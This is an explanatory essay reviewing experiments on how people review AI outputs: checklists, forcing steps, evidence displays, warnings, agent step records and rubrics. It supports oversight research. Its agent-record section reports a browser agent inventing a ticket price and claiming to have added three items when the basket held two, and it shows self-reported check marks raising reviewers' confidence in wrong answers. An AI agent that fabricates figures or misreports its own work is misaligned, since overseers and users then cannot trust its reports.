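The medical experiments moderately support naming specific possibilities over giving general warnings about bias. The security experiment is consistent with this, because its instruction to look for security flaws named a kind of fault, even though it wasn't a checklist. "Check whether the patch writes passwords to a log" should therefore be more useful than "Could you be anchoring on your first impression?" However, none of these experiments compared the two approaches in code review, and Sibbald and colleagues found no overall benefit from either kind of list.

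Keeping the list short is sensible advice, but little direct evidence supports it. In the security experiment, detection of the MD5 flaw was 11 percentage points higher with seven items than with 22, but this could easily be due to chance. The shorter list was also better matched to the code, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of length. Strickroth cites a study in which longer descriptions in a marking rubric made students' grading less accurate. The stronger argument for brevity is that lists take time to use. The students in Berlin spent about 50 to 80 seconds longer on each case when they had one.

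Evidence that lists help most with complex cases is mixed. In medicine, Shimizu and colleagues found that they do, but Kämmer and colleagues did not. In the experiment with outsourced developers, reviewers using the ordinary list did slightly better than those with no guidance on one large change and slightly worse on the other. Cases can also be complex for different reasons. A doctor may miss a rare disease because it doesn't come to mind, which a list can fix. But a long patch may be hard to review because its parts interact, and a reviewer who knows exactly what to look for could still fail to understand it.

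A novice may not know enough to answer a checklist's questions, as the participant who approved of MD5 shows. Most of the outsourced developers were new to reviewing, and they found few bugs with or without a list. Sibbald and colleagues think their lists may help novices, but the cardiology trainees who made fewer errors with a list in the earlier experiment were already specialising.

Experienced reviewers may still need a checklist, but of a different kind. For *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 real reviews of changes ranging from a few lines to more than 34,000. The reviewers usually began by finding out what the change was for. They then decided what to read or test as they went, comparing the code with the solution they would have expected. Software that forces reviewers through every section in a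 fixed order could interrupt this process. A few questions at the end would interfere less, although the researchers didn't test any checklists.

Reviewers also need to be able to investigate the items on the list. In another experiment that AHRQ summarises, trainee doctors used a checklist for examining the heart. Their accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, but the list helped only when they could gather more information while using it. The same should apply to a developer whose coding agent asks to run a script. A checklist question about whether the script deletes any files is useful only if the developer can open the script from the permission prompt.

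## Making reviewers commit, pause or justify before accepting an AI output

A reviewer can ignore a checklist, as some participants in the security experiment did. It is harder to ignore a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think or answer before they can accept an AI output. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to pause or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

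In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea of a forcing step to AI-assisted decisions. They argue that people rarely examine each AI suggestion, because careful analysis takes effort. Instead, people accept or reject suggestions based on their general view of how good the system is. Explanations often fail to help because people treat them as a sign of competence without checking their content. A forcing step is meant to interrupt this habit when people decide whether to accept a suggestion.

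| Step | What the reviewer does | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Records a verdict, then sees the AI's and can revise | The AI can't anchor the first judgement, and a disagreement makes the reviewer curious about the reason |
| Wait | Studies the case for 30 seconds before the AI's suggestion appears | The reviewer forms a view while waiting and compares the suggestion with it |
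| Ask for the AI's view | Sees the suggestion only after clicking a button | People may read advice more carefully, and resent it less, if they asked for it |
| Complete a partial explanation | Works out the missing part of the AI's reasoning | The reviewer has to follow the reasoning to fill the gap |
| Identify an assumption | States what a step in the AI's plan takes for granted | An assumption that doesn't fit the task becomes easier to see |
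| Ask "what if?" | Picks the most important step and says what would happen if it failed | The reviewer sees how much depends on that step |

The first three steps delay the AI's answer, so they suit cases where the reviewer has something else to judge first, such as a medical scan. Someone checking a machine-written brief has nothing to judge until the brief appears, though the delay could still work for a second AI's opinion of it. The last three steps apply directly to text, code and plans.

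### The first experiment with AI advice

Buçinca and colleagues analysed answers from 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Each person tried two versions of the task, which differed in whether the AI's suggestion appeared immediately, appeared only after they answered, waited or clicked, or did not appear at all.

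The table shows how people did at picking the right ingredient. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

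Forcing steps reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, with no significant difference between the three versions. But overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also seem to have rejected more good suggestions. If we treat each choice as accepting or rejecting the AI's ingredient, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.2 without a forcing step and 0.5 with one. People may have become slightly better at telling bad suggestions from good ones, as well as more suspicious, though these d′ values are rough estimates from group averages.

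At face value, a forcing step raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. With those effects, the step would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If following a bad suggestion did ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the step would be worth having if the AI were wrong more than about 3% of the time.

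The evidence that people disliked the forcing steps is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Participants found the versions with these steps more complex, rating their complexity 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the AI with an explanation. They were slightly less keen to use these versions often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but that difference could be due to chance. However, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose a review tool by its popularity could pick a bad one.

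Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of high scorers who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. The gains were more similar for picking the ingredient alone, at 21 points for high scorers and 17 for low scorers.

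Forcing steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence (n = 373). Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, especially among people with a low need for cognition, who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking. The people most likely to accept an output without thinking may therefore be the hardest to help with forcing steps.

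### Partial explanations and questions about plans

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on partial explanations. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested answer, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions.

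*AI Watchdog*, which appears to describe the same research, adds that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. If so, hiding part of the explanation made people work harder and rely on wrong answers more than showing all of it would have, at least on these tasks.

AI systems now often show users a plan before starting a long task. This could help users spot a misunderstanding early, but they may accept a plausible plan as readily as a plausible answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question about such plans with 214 people. Participants did five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

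One group of 45 people chose a step in the plan and identified the AI's assumptions behind it, either by picking from a list or in their own words. A group of 50 chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. Another 59 people did both tasks, and 60 did neither.

The group that answered the assumption question accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and the group that answered the what-if question accepted the most. Only these two groups differed significantly in over-reliance. Ghosh and colleagues call the assumption question the most effective at reducing over-reliance, but they did not show that it was better than asking no question.

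Overall workload was similar in all four groups. People found the assumption question alone less mentally demanding than both questions together. They rated both together as more helpful than either alone, but answering both did not clearly reduce over-reliance. Reviewers' opinions of a procedure are therefore a poor guide to whether it works.

A further analysis, which adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, contradicts the main result. In it, the odds of an accurate verdict were less than half as high with the assumption question as with no question. It also shows people doing better on faulty plans than on sound ones, the opposite of the unadjusted figures. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis was accidentally set up to predict wrong verdicts instead of right ones, in which case its results would support the assumption question. The paper does not resolve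 the contradiction.

Uneven dropout adds to the uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation. However, 15 fewer people finished in the assumption group than in the group asked no question, so those who stayed in the assumption group may have been more patient.

Before and after answering the questions, participants also rated how ready each output was. Comparing the two ratings could have shown whether the questions corrected more judgements than they made worse, but Ghosh and colleagues counted only whether a rating changed, not in which direction.

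Their interviews with 12 other people give a better idea of how an assumption question could help. Several participants went back to parts of the plan they had skipped, and one noticed that the plan relied on information the task didn't provide. Similarly, a developer who asks what a coding agent's third step assumes might realise that it depends on a recent backup of the database, and then check whether the backup exists.

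### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

On some review forms, reviewers can accept an output with one click but must write a comment or supply a correction to reject it.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this arrangement on 2,784 people. Participants looked at ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to mark it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the values themselves to control the errors. About half the participants also had to type the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

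People who had to type a correction rejected fewer values, missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. The abstract of the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), includes the extra misses but not the drop in false alarms. The typing requirement seems mainly to have made people less willing to reject values, without making them worse at telling right values from wrong ones.

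Requiring reviewers to give a reason only when they reject an output is harmful wherever missing an error does much more damage than a false alarm. A user who suspects that a command is dangerous should be able to refuse it with one click and explain later. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them. A company that wants a written record could instead ask for a one-line reason with either verdict, so that accepting is no easier than rejecting.

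By the same logic, requiring extra effort before accepting should make reviewers accept less readily. They would probably catch more faults but also reject more sound outputs. However, none of these experiments compared requiring effort to accept with requiring the same effort to reject.

Other changes had little effect. Some participants could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 payment if they were among the most accurate 10%. They did no better than the rest, perhaps because the bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it. Whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong also made no clear difference.

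The kind of error mattered far more. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A form that demands more effort doesn't help reviewers apply rules they don't know.

### Choosing who reviews

A week before the main task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. People with a low opinion of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but rejected more correct values.

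More than half of the values that counted were wrong, which favours sceptical reviewers, so the result doesn't show that companies in general should hire sceptics. Suppose a sceptic catches 10 more of every 100 errors than an enthusiast but wrongly rejects 5 more of every 100 sound outputs. The sceptic is then about 3.6 percentage points more accurate if four in every seven outputs are faulty, but about 4.3 points less accurate if only 5% are.

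Companies could also select reviewers for need for cognition, a general willingness to think. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a study of 1,000 students using ChatGPT, in which this trait mattered more than the desire to find out whether a particular claim was accurate. Instead of relying on a personality test, a company can give candidates a realistic mix of faulty and sound outputs and choose those who best tell them apart.

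Attitudes may matter most when developers evaluate their own systems. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably have a more favourable view of AI than other people do, and so may overlook more of its errors.

### Judging before or after the AI

Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's output is meant to protect their judgement from its influence, but that influence is often useful. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, by Agudo and colleagues, tested both orders with 150 people and a simulated AI. According to *Judge first, then ask*, an online lesson summarising the experiment, people who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice first did better.

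Answering first also doesn't ensure that people keep a correct answer. In the meal experiment, people working without AI picked the right ingredient for 49% of the meals the AI got wrong. Those who answered first also started without the AI's help. Yet on these meals the three forcing groups combined were right only 27% of the time, and the groups did not differ significantly. Many of those who answered first therefore probably started with the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one.

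A much larger analysis found that people were more reluctant to change their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks such as identifying skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and 20% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. They were only a little more likely to follow good advice than bad, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4.

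Berger and colleagues compared this approach with the hybrid confirmation tree, which adds a second person only when the first person's independent answer differs from the AI's. The tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate across the datasets. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of cases where it was correct, about twice as often as people changed their own minds.

This result is better evidence for asking someone else to settle a disagreement than for writing down your own answer before opening the AI's, which is the habit *Judge first, then ask* uses it to support. The comparison doesn't test that habit, because the tree also brings in a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In at least two of the datasets, on fake videos and rearrests, the people receiving advice had also answered before they saw it. Berger and colleagues also simulated the tree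 from answers people had already given.

The smaller experiment by Agudo and colleagues is more relevant to the effect of order alone, because it varied the order. It suggests that answering before seeing the AI's output makes people less responsive to the AI, whether the AI is right or wrong. A company should therefore have reviewers answer first where it is more worried about the AI's errors than about people ignoring good advice.

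The tree has the opposite weakness. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than giving people AI advice, though it was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. It came out ahead overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the first reviewer disagreed with a wrong AI answer, the second reviewer rejected that answer only 47% of the time, since cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. If a review is mainly meant to stop rare but serious errors, the first reviewer's objection should at least delay the action until someone has investigated it, even if the second reviewer sides with the AI.

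### When a check is worth the time

Every forcing step takes time, and most outputs may be sound. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the time involved and gives a rule for when a check is worth it. Let q be the share of outputs with a fault, κ the average number of minutes a reviewer takes to find a fault when there is one, c the minutes lost when a fault gets through, and R the minutes needed to repair a fault the reviewer finds.

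In the first minute of checking, the chance of finding a fault is about q/κ. Finding it saves c − R minutes, because the reviewer pays for a repair instead of the later damage. The minute is therefore worth spending if q(c − R)/κ is more than 1, which means

q > κ / (c − R)

If checking an output for faults takes five minutes on average, repairing a fault takes ten minutes, and a missed fault wastes ten hours, checking saves time overall when more than 5/590, or about 0.85%, of outputs are faulty. The threshold could be far lower for a permission prompt. If a user needs half a minute on average to check whether a command is dangerous, and running a dangerous one wastes three eight-hour working days, checking saves time when more than about one command in 2,900 is dangerous, assuming that refusing the command wastes no time.

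The model also gives the best checking time, κ ln(q/threshold). In the first example, if 5% of outputs are faulty, the reviewer should check each one for about nine minutes. About 0.85% of outputs would still contain a missed fault. That share would be the same if 10% were faulty, because the reviewer would check for longer. A better AI therefore saves reviewing time at first, without reducing the number of missed faults. That number falls only when the AI becomes good enough that checking is no longer worth the time, or when checking gets cheaper.

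It may be better to make AI outputs easier to check than to demand more effort from reviewers. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Showing evidence that people can check quickly would have the same advantage.

Lijo's model leaves out false alarms, although people rejected many correct values in the emissions task. It also assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the fault, but many people would probably never have found the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules.

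A forcing step also takes a fixed amount of time, so its benefit depends on how many faults it catches. Suppose a two-minute question catches a fifth of the faults that reviewers would otherwise accept, but also makes them reject another 2% of sound outputs, each of which takes up 30 minutes. The question then adds about 2.6 minutes per output. With the same figures for repair and damage as before, it is worthwhile only if faults that would otherwise get through make up more than 2.6/(0.2 × 590), or about 2.2%, of outputs. A company should therefore measure how many faults a question catches before adding it to every review.

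Reviewers who trust an AI too much will check too little, even if they apply the rule correctly. In the model's first example, a reviewer who believes the AI's error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per output, provided that the true rate is above 8.5%, but the extra faults lead to a net loss of 33.5 minutes per output. A reviewer who believes the error rate is ten times its true value loses only about seven minutes.

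Lijo, an independent researcher, tested this prediction on an AI reviewer rather than on people. The reviewer checked short business documents, each with nine figures, against companies' official filings. When Lijo told it that the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per document than when it was given the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of documents, compared with none when given the true rate.

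A company needs a lot of evidence before it can safely stop checking. In the first example, it would have to examine 352 outputs of the same kind and find no faults to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%.

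## What reviewers should be shown: evidence, AI verdicts, warnings and rubrics

Besides adding forcing steps, which make reviewers do more, a company can change what reviewers see while they decide. It might, for example, show a fact-checker's verdict beside a chatbot's answer, or a warning that other AI models disagree with it. These additions can take little of the reviewer's time, but they can mislead as well as help.

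### The evidence or the verdict

If a second AI has checked an answer before it reaches the reviewer, the review tool can show that AI's conclusion or only the sources it found. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared these options at Google DeepMind. People recruited online judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already given a verdict on each of the 1,918 sentences.

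The second AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that reached the most common verdict. Across all the sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. The comparison of displays concentrates on these sentences because a company would want people to check them.

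Jain and colleagues used ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without AI, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's work. The table shows three of the groups. The last column measures how well people told the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. It counts each judgement as agreeing or disagreeing with the AI's verdict, even if the person did not see that verdict.

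| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | about 0.9 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | about 1.2 |
| The same, plus reasons and a verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | about 1.0 |

(The 45% and the d′ values are calculated from the other figures. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for people without AI, but 67.3% fits the separate results for right and wrong verdicts.)

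Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasons and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but it also led people to accept many of its mistakes. Mostly, it made people more willing to agree with the AI. A confidence score did not prevent this over-reliance, even though every score on these sentences was 62% or lower, not much better than chance.

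It is less clear whether showing a verdict without reasons is safe. When the AI was wrong, people were somewhat less accurate with a bare verdict, or with reasons but no verdict, than without AI. Neither drop was significant, but at least one was estimated to be almost as large as the significant drop for a verdict with a confidence score.

Search results alone made no clear difference, so the benefit seems to come from having the AI select the relevant passages. But if the AI doesn't find the page that contradicts a claim, reviewers will see only quotations that support it.

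At the rates in the table, showing the AI's verdict to a single reviewer is the most accurate option only when the AI is right between 74% and about 76% of the time. Below that range, people do better with quotations alone, and above it, the AI alone is more accurate than people with either display. This calculation assumes that rates from difficult sentences would hold for easier ones.

Another group saw two full reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The opposing reports caused no over-reliance, but they did not help either. People were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people without AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and the two reports contained twice as much text as the next longest display, so people may have ignored them. In the experiment by Carro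 and colleagues, people did judge scientific claims more accurately after reading a debate. The DeepMind result may therefore reflect this version of debate more than debate in general.

The advantage of quotations disappeared as reviewers gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of people, those working alone judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a clear difference. People shown the full report, with its verdict and confidence score, were less accurate than those working alone.

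Practice may also have contributed to the paper's best result, 91.3% accuracy across all the sentences. This came from using the AI's verdict where it was confident and, for the rest, a majority vote of people shown quotations. Replacing those people's votes with first-round votes, made without AI help, gave 89.3%. But some of the people shown quotations had taken part before, and votes from practised people without AI help in the later round gave 90.3%.

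### Warnings that are wrong

Everyone who saw the AI's work in these experiments also saw warnings that it could be misleading, and any verdict was labelled as possibly incorrect. People still over-relied on the AI. Because no group saw the AI's work without the warnings, the experiments can't show whether the warnings reduced over-reliance.

Other research on general warnings has found mixed results. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen could be effective. Marking the individual words a model was unsure about reduced over-reliance, but it often slowed people down and did not reliably help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

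A disclaimer that appears beside every answer doesn't help reviewers decide which answers to doubt. Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific cue, built from ratings by three other AI models, and it raised scores by 7.6 percentage points among 72 AI-trained physicians. The researchers had planted errors in the AI's advice on three of the six cases. If the whole gain came from those three cases, scores on them rose by about 15 points on average. In the researchers' earlier trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points overall, so the cue may recover about half of the loss, although scores from separate trials are only loosely comparable.

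The cue can also be wrong. It can cast doubt on good advice or fail to flag bad advice, and reviewers may take the lack of a warning as approval. The DeepMind experiments give some idea of the harm, since the fact-checker's verdict was itself a cue about another AI's answer. When that verdict was wrong and came with reasons, people's accuracy fell from 61.5% to about 45%.

Suppose reviewers working alone miss 40% of faults. With a cue, they miss 20% of the faults it flags and 70% of those it does not flag, because the lack of a warning reassures them. If the cue flags 80% of faults, reviewers miss 30% overall. If it flags 60%, they miss 40%, the same as without it, and if it flags fewer than 60%, they miss more than they would alone.

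Warnings are also less likely to be correct when faults are rare. If a cue flags 80% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones, 89% of its warnings are correct when half the outputs are faulty, as in the trial, but only about 30% are correct when 5% are faulty. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong with flagged outputs may start to ignore the warnings, so the cue could work less well in ordinary use than in the trial.

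Using three models instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes, and the AI reviewers that Litvak tested tended to miss the same errors. A company using such cues should report reviewers' results separately for faults the cue flagged, faults it missed and sound outputs it wrongly flagged, because an average score can hide serious harm where the cue missed a fault. The DeepMind results also suggest that a warning should point to the doubtful claim and quote the relevant source so that reviewers can check it, but nobody seems to have compared this with a bare warning.

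### The record of an agent's steps

An AI agent may visit dozens of web pages before it answers a question. Many agents give the user a record that describes each step and includes screenshots. In principle, the user can find any mistake by reading the record.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that can control a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave the agent three tasks and could correct it as it worked. Together, the participants and the agent got one of nine completed pizza orders wrong, along with five of ten lists of tuna recipes and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

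The mistakes were small but changed the result. In the aquarium task, the agent made up a child's ticket price six times when it could not find one, and only three people noticed. It also assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, where residents pay a different price, and only two people noticed. One person who ordered pizza read in the record that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket contained two.

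Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary on finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification listing what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. But each kind of summary was used on different tasks, so people could have done better with the specification because its tasks were easier.

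People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely, because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each step properly. A reviewer who sees "find the ticket prices" followed by "calculate the savings" has no reason to suspect that one of the prices is invented.

The third study compared the full record with a new display that added a specification, highlighted the relevant passages and linked each requirement to them. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and two of each four were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

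| | Full record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People found the same number of errors with either display. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% because there were two fewer false alarms. Both this rise and the time saved could easily be due to chance.

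The change in confidence is a greater concern, although the study was too small to measure it precisely. With the full record, people felt less sure after accepting a wrong answer than after accepting a correct one, so a company could have used their doubt to choose which approvals to check again. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both, so their confidence no longer helped identify wrong approvals.

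The display's green check marks may be partly responsible. They were based on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these mistaken marks may have raised confidence. The check marks made the agent's claims look as if they had been inspected separately.

The list of assumptions seems more useful than the check marks. Several participants praised it, and in the second study two people used it to find errors. It would have shown the family at the aquarium that the agent had treated them as out-of-state visitors. But an agent can list only the assumptions it recognises, and two participants worried that a short list meant something was missing. Others wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, since a record of its actions may not make that obvious.

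AI reviewers can react to a detailed record in the opposite way. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The models also saw customer reviews, which always included the one that exposed the error. Some recommendations came with no record of the assistant's work, and others came with increasingly detailed claims that it had checked everything. The models caught at least 99% of the errors whatever the record, but as the claims became more detailed, the share of sound recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%.

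Chen and colleagues tested no human reviewers, and the results varied between AI models, with two from Anthropic barely changing. A company that tries out a display on AI reviewers therefore can't assume that people will respond in the same way. One remedy may still be worth testing on people, which is to name the restaurant in each review. The 39% and 60% come from a version without the names, and adding them greatly reduced false alarms.

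### Linking each claim to its source

A written answer is easier to check if each claim is linked to its source. PaperTrail, the system the 2026 paper is named after, splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches them to claims and evidence in the papers. It marks claims that the papers do not support and relevant points that the answer left out.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. The participants edited two AI-written texts about four papers on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and the other with a simpler tool that showed source passages. Their trust in the AI averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler tool. But they left about the same proportion of the AI's wording unchanged (75% with PaperTrail and 73% with the simpler tool), and they found PaperTrail harder to use.

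Lower trust therefore did not measurably change what people did. Time pressure is a likely reason. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per text, the system was slow, and more than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. One said the deadline made them depend on the AI more and check its results less. Someone reviewing AI outputs against a daily target is in a similar position.

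However, the amount of editing is a poor measure of over-reliance. A person who checks every claim and finds them all correct should change nothing, and one participant questioned the AI about its accuracy without editing the text. Someone else could rewrite half the sentences for style and leave a false claim in place. The study did not count how many errors people corrected, so PaperTrail may have improved their checking without changing how much they edited. To find out, researchers would need to plant false claims and omissions and count how many remained in the final texts.

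PaperTrail can also miss claims. On a set of texts in which people had marked the claims, it found 88% of them. A reviewer who checks only the claims it lists could miss an error in the others, as with any checklist.

### Good and bad rubrics

A rubric is a list of separate criteria on which a reviewer scores an output. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes some rubrics that score several qualities on a scale and others that turn each criterion into a yes-or-no question. Companies increasingly ask AI models to write rubrics, because experts would need a great deal of time to write one for every request.

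*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written rubrics with expert-written ones. It used 1,147 pairs of AI answers for which people had already recorded which was better. The selection favoured difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, so they could not tailor the criteria to one of them.

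In a small test, two experienced annotators judged 100 of the pairs using each kind of rubric. They chose the better answer 92% of the time with the expert rubrics and 61% with rubrics that Gemini had written. Guessing would have given 50%. Gemini itself scored 83% with the expert rubrics and 54% with its own.

The gap is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of pairs, but two annotators are too few to tell how other reviewers would respond. Nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, so we can't tell whether the expert rubrics improved judgements or the generated ones made them worse. The 92% may also overstate the annotators' accuracy, because the experts who wrote the rubrics probably shared the standards of the people who had chosen the better answers, and agreeing with those people doesn't prove a judgement correct.

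Still, one of the paper's examples shows how a bad rubric can mislead a careful reviewer. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The expert rubric requires the answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The generated rubric requires only that the arithmetic be correct for whatever rate the answer assumes. A reviewer who follows the generated rubric will approve an answer that invents a rate of 3% and reject one that asks the user for the rate, and might judge better by following it less closely.

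Another user asks for a program that converts every query from one database language to another, which is unrealistic. The expert rubric rewards pointing this out and handling a clearly defined subset. The AI wrote a rubric that is based on the task being possible and checks for particular programming tools the user never requested. In both examples, the AI wrote criteria for carrying out the request as given, although the main test of a good answer was whether it identified the problem with the request.

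Longer rubrics did not solve this. Three of the five methods for generating rubrics with AI averaged more than 13 criteria per request but still missed about half or more of the experts' criteria. Across all five methods, the rubrics included between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the experts' lists. Giving Gemini more of the experts' criteria did help, raising its accuracy from 75% with two criteria to 85% with eight.

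Even a good rubric needs a rule for combining the results on each criterion. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, an AI judge found that both answers failed an essential requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria. A person adding up check marks could do the same. The rubric should therefore specify which failures mean rejection, regardless of how the output does on the other criteria.

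When reviewers disagree about a criterion, the obvious response is to rewrite it more clearly. Han and Kim (2026) tested this on AI judges in *Agreement Without Alignment*. Five models scored outputs from three datasets, and an AI editor then rewrote the criteria on which they disagreed most, without seeing any human ratings.

On news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092) on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two judges. Their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. For comparison, Han and Kim also had the editor rewrite an equal number of other criteria, chosen at random. Agreement with people was slightly higher after these random edits in all three datasets, though the differences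 could be due to chance.

This evidence is about machines, and human reviewers might use a clearer rubric differently, but the same thing could happen to them. Suppose half of a company's reviewers think "complete" means that an answer covers every part of the question, and half think it means that the answer is long. Redefining "complete" as "at least 500 words" would end the disagreement but make the verdicts worse. Before adopting a new wording, the company should have reviewers apply the old and new versions to outputs whose correct verdicts are known, including some sound outputs.

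## Which procedures carry over to red-teaming

Most of the reviewers in these experiments judged outputs that someone else had produced. Red-teaming involves both finding inputs that make a system fail and deciding whether each result counts as a failure. People looking for failures need to try different approaches, since ten people who all try the same trick will find only one weakness. When they judge the results, however, they need to apply the same standard, or the count of failures means little. A procedure that helps with one task can therefore hinder the other.

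### Open instructions and set parameters

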